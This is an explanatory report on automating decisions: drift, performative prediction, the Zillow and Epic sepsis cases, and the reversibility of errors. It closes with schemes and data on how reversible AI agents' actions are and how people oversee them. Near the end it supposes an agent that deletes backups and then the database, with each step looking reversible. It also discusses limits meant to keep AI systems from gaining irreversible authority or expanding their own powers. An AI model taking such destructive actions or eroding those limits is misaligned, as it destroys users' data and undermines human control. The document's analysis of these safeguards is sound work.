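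*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes predictable changes, such as hotter summers and cooler winters, from its definition of drift because they are part of the pattern. A shop that gets three times as many refund claims every January can give its model the date as an input. A bank can likewise account for one source of drift by adding the central bank's interest rate as an input to its loan model. But this works only if the training data cover both high and low rates, because a model trained on ten years of near-zero rates has no examples of what happens at 5 percent.

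### When the system changes what it predicts

People adapt to systems that make decisions about them. If an online shop automatically pays every refund claim under 40 euros, some customers will learn to claim 39. A 39-euro claim is then more likely to be dishonest than before, so the shop's own rule has caused concept drift. Adapting isn't always cheating, though. A loan applicant who pays off a credit card to get a better score may become a safer borrower, while one who pays it off with money from a cousin has probably only improved the score.

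A system can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to beat it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call predictions that influence their own target performative. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such predictions can change both the outcome for a given person and the mix of people the system sees. The bank's high rate, for example, may also drive the safest applicants to another bank.

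In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, θ stands for the settings of the model (not the state of the world, as it did earlier), and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. The model's expected loss in actual use, its performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

where Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the loss from the model's prediction for that case. θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data on which they turn out right or wrong.

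The usual remedy for drift is retraining. In a hypothetical example, 4 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the actual default rate by half a point. A model trained on the old data predicts 4 percent, and 6 percent default. After retraining, it predicts 6 percent, and 7 percent default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 7.5 percent, then 7.75 percent, and so on towards 8 percent, where the prediction and the outcome agree. The model then looks perfectly accurate, although half of the defaults result from its own predictions.

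Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. If each percentage point of predicted risk added more than a point to the default rate, the predictions in the example would keep rising with each retraining.

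A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. The bank's accuracy figures wouldn't show such a problem, so the bank would need another small random experiment, this time charging a few high-risk borrowers the standard rate.

### Why the checklists disagree

Published advice conflicts on whether to automate decisions when conditions change. In 1951, Fitts and the other psychologists thought human flexibility mattered most in changing systems. The IBM marketing article *When Should You Automate a Business Decision?* recommends automating "highly variable" decisions, but later reserves full automation for predictable, low-risk decisions and leaves unpredictable, high-stakes ones to people with software support.

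Two other vendors treat change as a reason to automate. FICO, which sells credit scores and decision software, lists rules that change often or must change quickly among the signs that a decision suits automation, and its *Tom Davenport and Decision Automation* calls this "often the key driver". The first question in Oracle's *Choose Between Predictable and Adaptive Automation* is whether "requirements or inputs change frequently". If they don't, Oracle recommends predictable automation, which follows fixed rules. If they do, the reader answers seven more questions, including whether inconsistent results are acceptable and whether the process is free of strict requirements such as regulation. Oracle recommends adaptive automation, which learns from data and adjusts to circumstances, only if all eight answers are yes.

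FICO and Fitts can both be right, because they are concerned with different kinds of change. FICO is talking about written rules, which somebody changes deliberately and on a known date. When a government raises a tax rate, a programmer can update one number and every case will be right the next morning, whereas a thousand clerks would need a memo, which some would miss. Fitts's advice makes most sense for changes that nobody announces.

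Oracle's first question has this ambiguity because it treats requirements and inputs as the same thing. The fuel price is an input that changes constantly, yet a fixed formula handles it. Changing inputs do favour an adaptive system when their form changes as well as their value. If suppliers keep redesigning their invoices, a program that looks for the total in the bottom right-hand corner will fail, but a language model will probably still find it.

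The ambiguity is only part of the explanation, since vendors also have products to sell. Every route through Oracle's eight questions ends in one of two kinds of automation, and none leaves the decision to a person. Neither FICO nor Oracle gives figures on how often automated decisions go wrong after a change.

### Detecting drift before the harm builds up

Few decisions are perfectly stable, so it is more useful to ask whether an organisation would detect drift faster than the harm accumulates. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises overnight from 1 to 3 percent. That causes 200 extra errors a day. If someone notices and fixes the problem after one day, the total is 200, and if it takes 30 days, it is 6,000. In general, the extra harm is

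N × Δe × L × T

where N is the number of decisions a day, Δe is the rise in the error rate, L is the cost of error and T is the number of days until someone fixes the problem.

T depends partly on how many decisions people check. If staff check 100 random decisions a day, they should find about 5 errors in five days at the old error rate and 15 at the new one. An alarm set at 11 errors would detect the change within five days almost nine times out of ten, and would go off by chance about once a year when the error rate hadn't changed. In those five days the system would have made 1,000 extra errors. With 1,000 checks a day, staff should find about 10 errors a day at the old rate and 30 at the new one, so they could detect the change in a single day.

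The value of the faster alarm depends on how much an error costs. At 4 euros a check, the larger sample costs an extra 1.3 million euros a year, and it prevents about 800 errors each time the system drifts. If an error costs 40 euros, that saves about 32,000 euros per drift, and the system would have to drift about 41 times a year to justify the expense. If an error costs 5,000 euros, it saves about 4 million euros per drift, so one drift a year is enough.

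T also depends on how soon anyone can know the right answer. A clerk can investigate a refund claim the same day, but a bank may need a year to find out which borrowers default, and by then it will have made a year's worth of loans with the worse model. Meanwhile, it can watch faster signals, such as the mix of applicants, the share it approves and the number of complaints. These signals are imperfect because the mix of applicants, P(x), can change harmlessly, and the chance that a given applicant defaults, P(y | x), can change while the mix stays the same.

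The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals in the study, the share of patients triggering alerts had already risen from 9 to 15 percent in the third week of the outbreak. A simple daily chart of that share might therefore have prompted staff to review the alerts about a week earlier.

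### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property-listings company, began buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers programme used an algorithm and a team of pricing analysts to make cash offers, then renovated and resold the houses. The decision about how much to offer recurred thousands of times, and each resale showed whether the offer had been right. But the price a house would fetch kept changing, and Zillow learned about each change only when it resold the house.

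In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow discovered a house's real price when it sold the house, and it was buying about three for each one it sold. In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close its home-buying programme. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" far exceeded what the company had expected.

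Zillow's managers may have been as much to blame as its algorithm, though the case is often told as a failure of the algorithm. According to court orders in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, investors who sued alleged that managers wanted to catch up with competitors and raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent, under a plan called Project Ketchup. The investors also alleged that Zillow had cut contractors' pay and workloads, that many contractors turned down its jobs, and that unsold houses piled up. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company says the investors' complaint is about manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate, and repeats that it closed the programme because it couldn't predict prices well enough.

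According to the investors, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and faced losses of up to 569 million dollars, or about 32,000 dollars a home. Its revenue for the quarter came to about 387,000 dollars per home sold, and 7 percent of that is about 27,000 dollars. So the alleged increases, if near the 7 percent maximum, could account for most of the loss on a house even if the algorithm had been right.

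Whatever the mix of causes, Zillow could have limited the damage by not buying homes so much faster than it sold them. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, October 2026) reports that the company agreed to the settlement three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. A court still has to approve it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), examined 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive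 Care*, the model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Drift doesn't seem to have been the main reason Epic's sepsis tool was less accurate than claimed. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model had learned to predict something other than what hospitals wanted to know. For a hospital, this has the same effect as drift, because an error rate measured under other conditions doesn't apply to its own patients.

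Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so false alarms were still common. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score indicated quite different risks at different sites.

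The study also ran into performative prediction. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A doctor who sees an alert may be more likely to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers thought the effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate didn't change noticeably after the new version came in, but they said there is no standard solution.

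### When the supplier changes the model

Zillow and the hospitals faced changes in the world around their systems, but a company that rents a language model can also find that the model itself has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that in 2023 the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent in three months, without any change of version. Extra formatting around the code is enough to stop it running, so the model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming, but a program that ran its output directly would still have failed.

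More recent models change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model name had stayed the same.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, in which the supplier keeps the model but changes its delivery, from product drift, in which the supplier replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. After either, an earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and nothing in the audit result shows this. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a company's compliance documents can go out of date in the same way, because they may refer to a model its customers no longer use.

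To catch such changes, a company can keep a fixed set of test cases and run them through the system regularly. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two successive versions reach different outcomes:

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t gives for case x. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 old loan applications through both versions and the outcome differs in 60, so D is 6 percent. The new version may have corrected 60 mistakes. Or it may have corrected 30 and made 30 new ones. The error rate would then be the same, but 30 people who would have got the right answer would now get the wrong one.

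Some of those differences may be due to chance. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the same version of a model twice, the answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7 percent in another, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes. The bank should therefore find out how often the old version's answers differ when it is given the same cases twice, before it draws strong conclusions from a D of 6 percent.

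*Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic tests that block an update until it meets set standards. This is a good idea if the company can keep using the old version in the meantime. But if the supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the company cannot block the update, and the tests can only help it notice the change sooner.

### Retraining, fixed rules and people

Retraining keeps a system up to date but makes its behaviour harder to predict and explain. Oracle acknowledges that adaptive systems need monitoring and can behave in ways nobody anticipates, while predictable ones are easier to audit but fail when something unexpected happens. Each retraining also produces a partly new system, so 300 error-free cases from the old version don't put an upper limit on the new version's error rate. If the bank refuses someone in April whom it would have accepted in March, it needs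 to have kept both versions to explain why.

Retraining a model more often isn't always better. A bank that makes 20,000 loans a year, of which 3 percent default, has 1,800 defaults in three years of data but only 50 in one month. With only 50, chance alone will often move the measured default rate from 3 to 3.4 percent or back, and a model retrained every month on that month's data will follow these random movements. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that deliberately slow retraining to prevent large jumps between versions. These methods also make the model slower to follow a real change.

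People respond late too, so leaving the decision to them doesn't solve the problem. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it. The officials behind Robodebt kept their rule for years after lawyers first questioned it.

People have an advantage when a change is sudden and public. In March 2020 every doctor knew there was a new disease, while a model that used only vital signs, test results and similar data did not have that information. Computers probably have the advantage when a change is slow. A loan officer who handles a few hundred loans a year can't tell whether the default rate has risen from 3 to 4 percent, but a computer that records all 20,000 of the lender's loans can. Instability is therefore a reason to leave a decision to people only if they would notice the change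 and act on it sooner than a well-monitored system would.

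## Reversibility: whether a mistake can be undone

People and machines both notice some changes late, so a lot depends on whether anyone can undo the mistakes they make in the meantime. "Can we undo it?" is too vague a question, because the answer depends on what counts as undoing. Five narrower questions are more useful:

- What does undoing restore? A shop that wrongly refused a refund can still pay the 40 euros, but the customer may already have told friends to shop elsewhere.
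- Who can do it? A bank can reopen a loan application in a minute, while the applicant can only ask.
- What does it cost, and who pays?
- How soon can it happen? Unfreezing a bank account takes a second, but if the bank takes three weeks to decide, the customer may have missed a rent payment.
- Will anyone notice that something needs undoing? A bank doesn't find out which of the people it refused would have repaid, so it has no reason to reopen their cases.

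A decision can become harder to reverse over time. A week after closing a hospital ward, a health authority can probably reopen it by phoning the staff. A year later, the nurses have other jobs and the rooms may have been turned into offices.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that the reversibility of environmental damage may be a matter of how much it costs to undo, with no clear line between reversible and irreversible. In one sense every decision is irreversible, because nobody gets the time back, so someone has to say which effects matter. Sunstein also points out that a permanent loss can be trivial, like that of a wisdom tooth. An action that is easy to reverse can also do permanent harm. An engineer can switch a hospital's power back on after 20 minutes, but a patient on a ventilator may have died by then.

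### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns things to exactly the state they were in before the decision, whereas compensation makes up for an effect that nobody can fully undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives examples involving AI agents. An agent that has created a file can restore the earlier state by deleting it. An agent that has booked a ticket can compensate by cancelling it for a fee, and one that has sent a mistaken email can compensate by sending a correction. If an agent has deleted the only copy of some data, restoration and compensation may both be impossible.

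Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the prior state exists.
2. Whoever has to undo the change already has the power to write the old state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

Suppose a shop's pricing system cuts the price of a 900-euro laptop to 90 euros at two in the morning. The shop has yesterday's price list, and its staff can restore the old price in seconds. If nobody visited the page, this fully undoes the mistake. If 30 customers bought the laptop, the shop must also honour the orders or cancel them and apologise.

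Restoring the exact prior state can also be the wrong aim. Waghmare and Sufi point out that restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later work. Similarly, a company that restores last night's database to remove one bad entry may lose a day's orders. The company wants to remove the bad entry and keep everything added since, which is harder than restoring the whole database.

Compensation works best when the loss is money. Sunstein argues that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from any sum of money. The same is true of smaller losses. If a storage company deletes someone's only photographs of a dead parent, it can pay damages but can't replace the photographs. Even Robodebt's repayments didn't give people back the time they had spent disputing false debts. So the loss from an error, L in the earlier formula, should include whatever the payment doesn't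 make up for.

### One-way and two-way doors

Many managers know this criterion from Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, in which Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, compared decisions to doors. One-way doors are consequential decisions that are irreversible or nearly so, and Bezos argued that companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which a company can go back through if it dislikes the result. Bezos wanted "high judgment individuals or small groups" to make those quickly.

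Bezos worried mainly that large companies use the slow process for every decision and stop experimenting. He adds in a footnote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions go extinct before they get large, so there is "undoubtedly some survivorship bias". This bias also makes Amazon's success weak evidence for the rule, since companies that mistook an irreversible decision for a reversible one may no longer exist.

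The next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommended making most decisions with about 70 percent of the information one would like to have. Bezos argued that waiting for 90 percent is usually too slow, and that mistakes may do a company less harm than delay if it corrects them quickly.

The two kinds of door don't cover every decision. A typo in a newsletter is irreversible but hardly matters. A price rise across the shop matters, but the shop can reverse it the next day. A later Amazon letter partly deals with this by defining a two-way door as one where going back has "few (if any) ramifications". But the letters are about how quickly people should decide and how many should take part, not which decisions to leave to people and which to give to machines.

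### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the best-known version of the argument in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, which Sunstein describes, an authority must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it can't bring back a forest that loggers have cut down. When the authority may later learn what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this value as that of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

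Suppose an action gains 100 if conditions are good, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 120 if they are bad. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

The result is positive, so someone choosing between now and never would act. But suppose that waiting a month costs 10 and reveals the conditions. The decision-maker can then act only if they are good, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

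Now suppose that someone can fully undo the action for 10 as soon as it turns out badly. Acting now is then worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

So it is better to act now if undoing the action costs less than 25, and better to wait if undoing it costs more or is impossible.

If the action is irreversible, waiting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 48, the 0.4 probability of bad conditions times the loss of 120. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) derives the same quantity in a more general form, as the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could.

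The example assumes that someone always notices when the action has turned out badly. If they notice with probability q, acting now is worth 12 + 44q, which is less than the 50 from waiting when q is below about 86 percent. So if people miss one mistake in five, waiting a month is better than acting now, even though the action can be undone at a loss of 10.

Waiting is useful only if the decision-maker learns something from it. Waiting a month and learning nothing reduces the value of acting from 12 to 2. Graham-Tomasi adds that information has no effect if it can't show that the decision was wrong. If acting in bad conditions brought a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 120, it would be the right choice whether conditions were good or bad.

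Many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much of the forest to clear. Graham-Tomasi proves that if each further hectare brings a smaller benefit, expecting to learn more never increases the amount worth clearing at first, and usually reduces it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this effect is more general than economists had recognised, but doesn't hold when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

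The few estimates of how much reversibility matters in practice vary a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before they could learn more was over 75 percent of what they were willing to pay.

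### From waiting to a person

This argument favours waiting, but a program can also compare 50 with 12 and wait. To conclude that a person should make an irreversible decision, we need the further premise that a person would make less harmful mistakes than a machine, or would be more likely to wait when waiting is worthwhile.

There is some evidence that people do wait. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that participants' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less. But the experiment used portfolio and investment choices, and it shows only that people respond in the right direction, not that they do so better than a program would. Zillow had people and an algorithm working together, and it still bought about three houses for each one it sold.

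Irreversibility makes mistakes more expensive, which increases the advantage of whoever is more accurate, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases and a person in 3 percent. If a mistake costs 50 euros, using the machine saves an average of 50 cents per decision. If the mistake is irreversible and costs 5,000 euros, using the machine saves an average of 50 euros. If the error rates were swapped, using the person would save the same amounts.

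A better argument for having a person check the machine's decisions is that when mistakes can't be undone, even a check that catches only half of them can easily be worthwhile, as the example of the deleted database showed. But the same calculation would justify having a second machine do the check, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Some of the benefit of human approval may come from the delay. If a refund waits overnight for a clerk, the missing parcel has time to turn up. The delay helps even if the clerk approves every refund, but in that case a timer could provide it at a lower cost.

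### Mistakes that only look reversible

Suppose a hospital's system emails a test result to the wrong person, and an administrator deletes the message from that person's inbox ten minutes later. The deletion undoes the mistake almost completely if nobody has read the message, but a recipient who has read it still knows the result. The hospital often can't tell whether this has happened, since a phone may have shown the first two lines on its locked screen. A safer policy is to treat sending the email as irreversible and hold it for a few minutes first.

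Correcting a mistaken loan refusal may not undo the harm. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage on 3 March because someone typed a monthly income of 2,400 euros instead of 4,200. The applicant complains, and on 20 March the bank corrects the figure and offers the loan, but the seller sold the house to someone else on 12 March. The bank's records show a mistake that it fully corrected at almost no cost, even though the applicant lost the house. The bank can pay compensation but can't make the new owner sell. A correction within two days would probably have saved the purchase, so the deadline for reviewing refusals should depend on how fast houses sell rather than on the bank's workload.

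A series of reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose a company has 40 refund clerks. Every three months it automates another type of claim and doesn't replace the two clerks who leave. It could reverse any early step by hiring two people and having the remaining clerks train them. After five years, no clerks are left to train anyone, and the company's other software may no longer accept decisions entered by hand.

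Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how this happens. Organisations cut staff, let the procedures for exceptions lapse and build tools designed for a machine's output, each a reasonable step by itself. A manager who checked each step for reversibility could approve nearly all of them. It would help to ask once a year whether the company could still return to the way it worked three years ago. The company could also keep a few clerks deciding a sample of claims by hand, to preserve the skill and help detect drift.

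Shu and Wei also examine how small chances of an irreversible loss add up over many actions. The chance of at least one such loss is 1 minus the chance of none, calculated as before. If the risk is one in 10,000 per action, the chance is 63 percent after 10,000 actions and 95 percent after 30,000. An agent that seems safe on each job can therefore be almost certain to cause an irreversible loss eventually.

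### When doing nothing is irreversible

In the forest example, doing nothing keeps the choice open, but in many decisions it doesn't. Sunstein observes that there are often irreversible losses whichever option is chosen. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on equipment to cut them can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. Commentators have used option value to argue for both. Sunstein thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the investment, but he bases that on a comparison of the losses, not on irreversibility alone.

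Waiting can be as irreversible as acting. If a doctor waits for another test before treating suspected sepsis, the infection has more time to spread, and the patient may die.

Delay can also reduce the benefit of an action or remove the chance to take it, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. In the numerical example, suppose the action is still possible after a month only with probability w. Waiting is then worth 60w − 10, which is more than 12 only if w is above about 37 percent.

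It isn't always safe for a machine to stop and ask a person. A cockpit system that takes the controls to avoid hitting the ground is useful because the pilot may not respond in time. Somebody therefore has to choose what happens while a machine waits for an answer. A good default is the outcome that does the least lasting harm, which may mean acting. For example, a bank's fraud system that can't reach a customer could let a small payment at a petrol station go through but hold a transfer of the customer's life savings.

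### Paying for reversibility

Reversibility depends partly on design. Zhai and colleagues note that a better planner can't unsend an email, so reducing the unavoidable difficulty of undoing things means changing the tools or the order of the work. An agent organising a conference can book refundable rooms and hold the drafted invitations until the organiser has settled the date.

One common method is staged release, in which a company first tries a new system on a small share of cases. Suppose a shop with 2,000 refund claims a week has a new rule that saves 2 euros per claim if it is sound and loses 30 euros per claim if it is faulty. There is a 10 percent chance that it is faulty, and the shop needs two weeks to find out. Using it for all 4,000 claims in that time has an expected value of

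4,000 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30) = −4,800 euros

Using the rule for only 5 percent of the claims reduces the expected loss to 240 euros, but it also gives up most of the savings if the rule is sound. If the chance of a fault were below about 6 percent, the shop would do better on average by releasing the rule to everyone at once.

The trial also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one claim in 500, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 200 claims in the trial will show it.

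Waiting periods delay the irreversible step so that someone can cancel it, which helps only if people use the time to reconsider. Suppose a bank holds large transfers to new recipients for a day. One in 1,000 is a scam costing 8,000 euros, and in half of those cases the customer realises and cancels within the day. The hold then saves an average of 4 euros per transfer, so it is worthwhile if a day's delay costs the average customer less than that.

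Backups can restore deleted data only if they work. In the earlier example, a tested backup reduced the loss from a deleted database from 2 million euros to 5,000, and the expected loss to 50 cents a job. If the backup fails one time in ten, the average loss per deletion is 204,500 euros, or about 20 euros a job. A 5-euro human check that catches half the mistakes is then worthwhile again. But almost all of the expected loss comes from the backup failing, so testing it may be a better use of the money.

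Letting one person undo a decision can harm someone else. A seller who has shipped a laptop wants the payment to be final. Someone who asks a company to erase their medical history wants the erasure to be permanent, and a backup kept in case of mistakes defeats the purpose.

### Irreversibility as a limit on automation

Shu and Wei go further and treat the control of irreversibility as the central problem of AI safety. They argue that nobody can prove that a capable AI system will always be right, so institutions should make sure that no single system can cause irreversible harm. They propose three limits:

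- AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions.
- They have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems and privileged passwords.
- They can't expand their own powers beyond a small, fixed rate without outside approval.

Shu and Wei present a proof that control stays with human institutions as long as these limits hold. The approach is appealing partly because permissions are easier to check than behaviour. A bank can confirm that an agent has no password for sending money, but it cannot show through testing that an agent with the password will never misuse it.

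The proof adds fairly little, though, because the limits already require people to authorise every irreversible decision. Keeping those limits in place is the hard part, and Shu and Wei themselves explain why organisations tend to weaken them. They also warn that a person who approves a machine's proposals under time pressure may have no real control.

Where the first limit applies is also hard to say. Shu and Wei define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, so someone has to decide how large. Under a strict reading, the cockpit system could not pull up, although not pulling up is irreversible too. A system that overcharges a million customers by 5 euros each does a lot of harm even if the company can refund them all. Shu and Wei acknowledge that their argument is theoretical and still needs testing against data from particular industries.

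Li (2026) claims in *Metis AI* that irreversibility is one of five properties that make some computer-based tasks lastingly resistant to automation. Examples include a judge publishing a sentence and an oncologist starting a patient on chemotherapy. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat a decision as a single calculation and undervalue the chance to learn more.

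But the calculation that favoured waiting by 50 to 12 was itself an expected-value calculation. The OECD explains that the usual cost-benefit rule goes wrong because it compares only the options of committing now, and that adding waiting to the options corrects this. Li also says that optimisation is the wrong approach when the possible loss is unbounded. A person would face this problem equally, especially if doing nothing could also lead to an unbounded loss.

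One of Li's own examples also counts against treating irreversibility alone as a barrier to automation. Li uses a 500-million-dollar algorithmic trade to show that a task can be irreversible without being socially complicated, but a machine can already carry out that trade. Li does say that the most resistant tasks have at least three of the five properties, so the claim is more plausible for the judge than for the trader.

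Li's criticism applies to many simple systems. A model trained to sort loan applications into "accept" and "refuse" can't wait for more information, because those are its only two outputs. The bank could add a third, such as a request for a missing payslip.

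## Reversibility applied to the actions of AI agents

A bank can work out in advance how reversible a loan refusal is, because its model makes the same kind of decision every time. An AI agent's actions are harder to list. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of actions that nobody wrote down beforehand.

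It makes more sense to judge the reversibility of each action an agent takes than of the task as a whole. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy up a customer list. The agent opens some files, compares the entries, merges duplicates in a copy of the list, and then emails 400 customers to ask for their current address. Every step is reversible except sending the emails. If the manager had to put the whole task in one category, the agent would either have to ask before opening a file or be free to send the emails without asking.

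### How often agents do something irreversible

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context. By Claude's estimate:

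- 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer
- 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way
- 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones.

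If every call had the same 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task with 200 calls would have an 80 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action. The chance probably varies between tasks, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails, while one that edits code may send none. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, so the irreversible share could rise as agents take on other work.

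Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

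These figures are a little old. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on its Pro, Max and Team plans now get, by default, a mode in which software decides which actions need a person's permission. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the share of actions that are irreversible.

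The bigger weakness is that the study judged each call in isolation. Suppose an agent deletes last month's backups, which looks harmless because the database still exists. An hour later it deletes the database, which looks recoverable to anyone who assumes there are backups. Each call could pass as reversible, but together they destroy the data. From single calls, Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a person later checked an agent's output or whether an action was real, and it thinks many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

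### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose a scheme for sorting actions before an agent takes them. It has five classes, each with a suggested rule:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, as the action changes nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
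| R2 | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking a room that the agent can cancel for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Emailing a confidential report to a customer | Never act without a person's authorisation |

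An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration, including that no outsider has seen the change. Each action gets the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues published a scheme with four classes: idempotent (by which they mean that the action leaves the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. These correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. Zhai and colleagues count a mistaken email as compensable, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, since a correction doesn't make the recipient forget. R4 is the better class for an email that discloses a confidential report, but "compensable" is good enough for one that gives the wrong meeting time.

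R3 has no counterpart in the four-class scheme, which classifies actions by whether they can be undone but not by who can undo them. Who can undo an action matters a good deal for agents, because some actions can be reversed only by a supplier's engineers and not by the agent itself.

The two schemes also have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want agents to cope when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. They tested a method that goes back only as far as the first step that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

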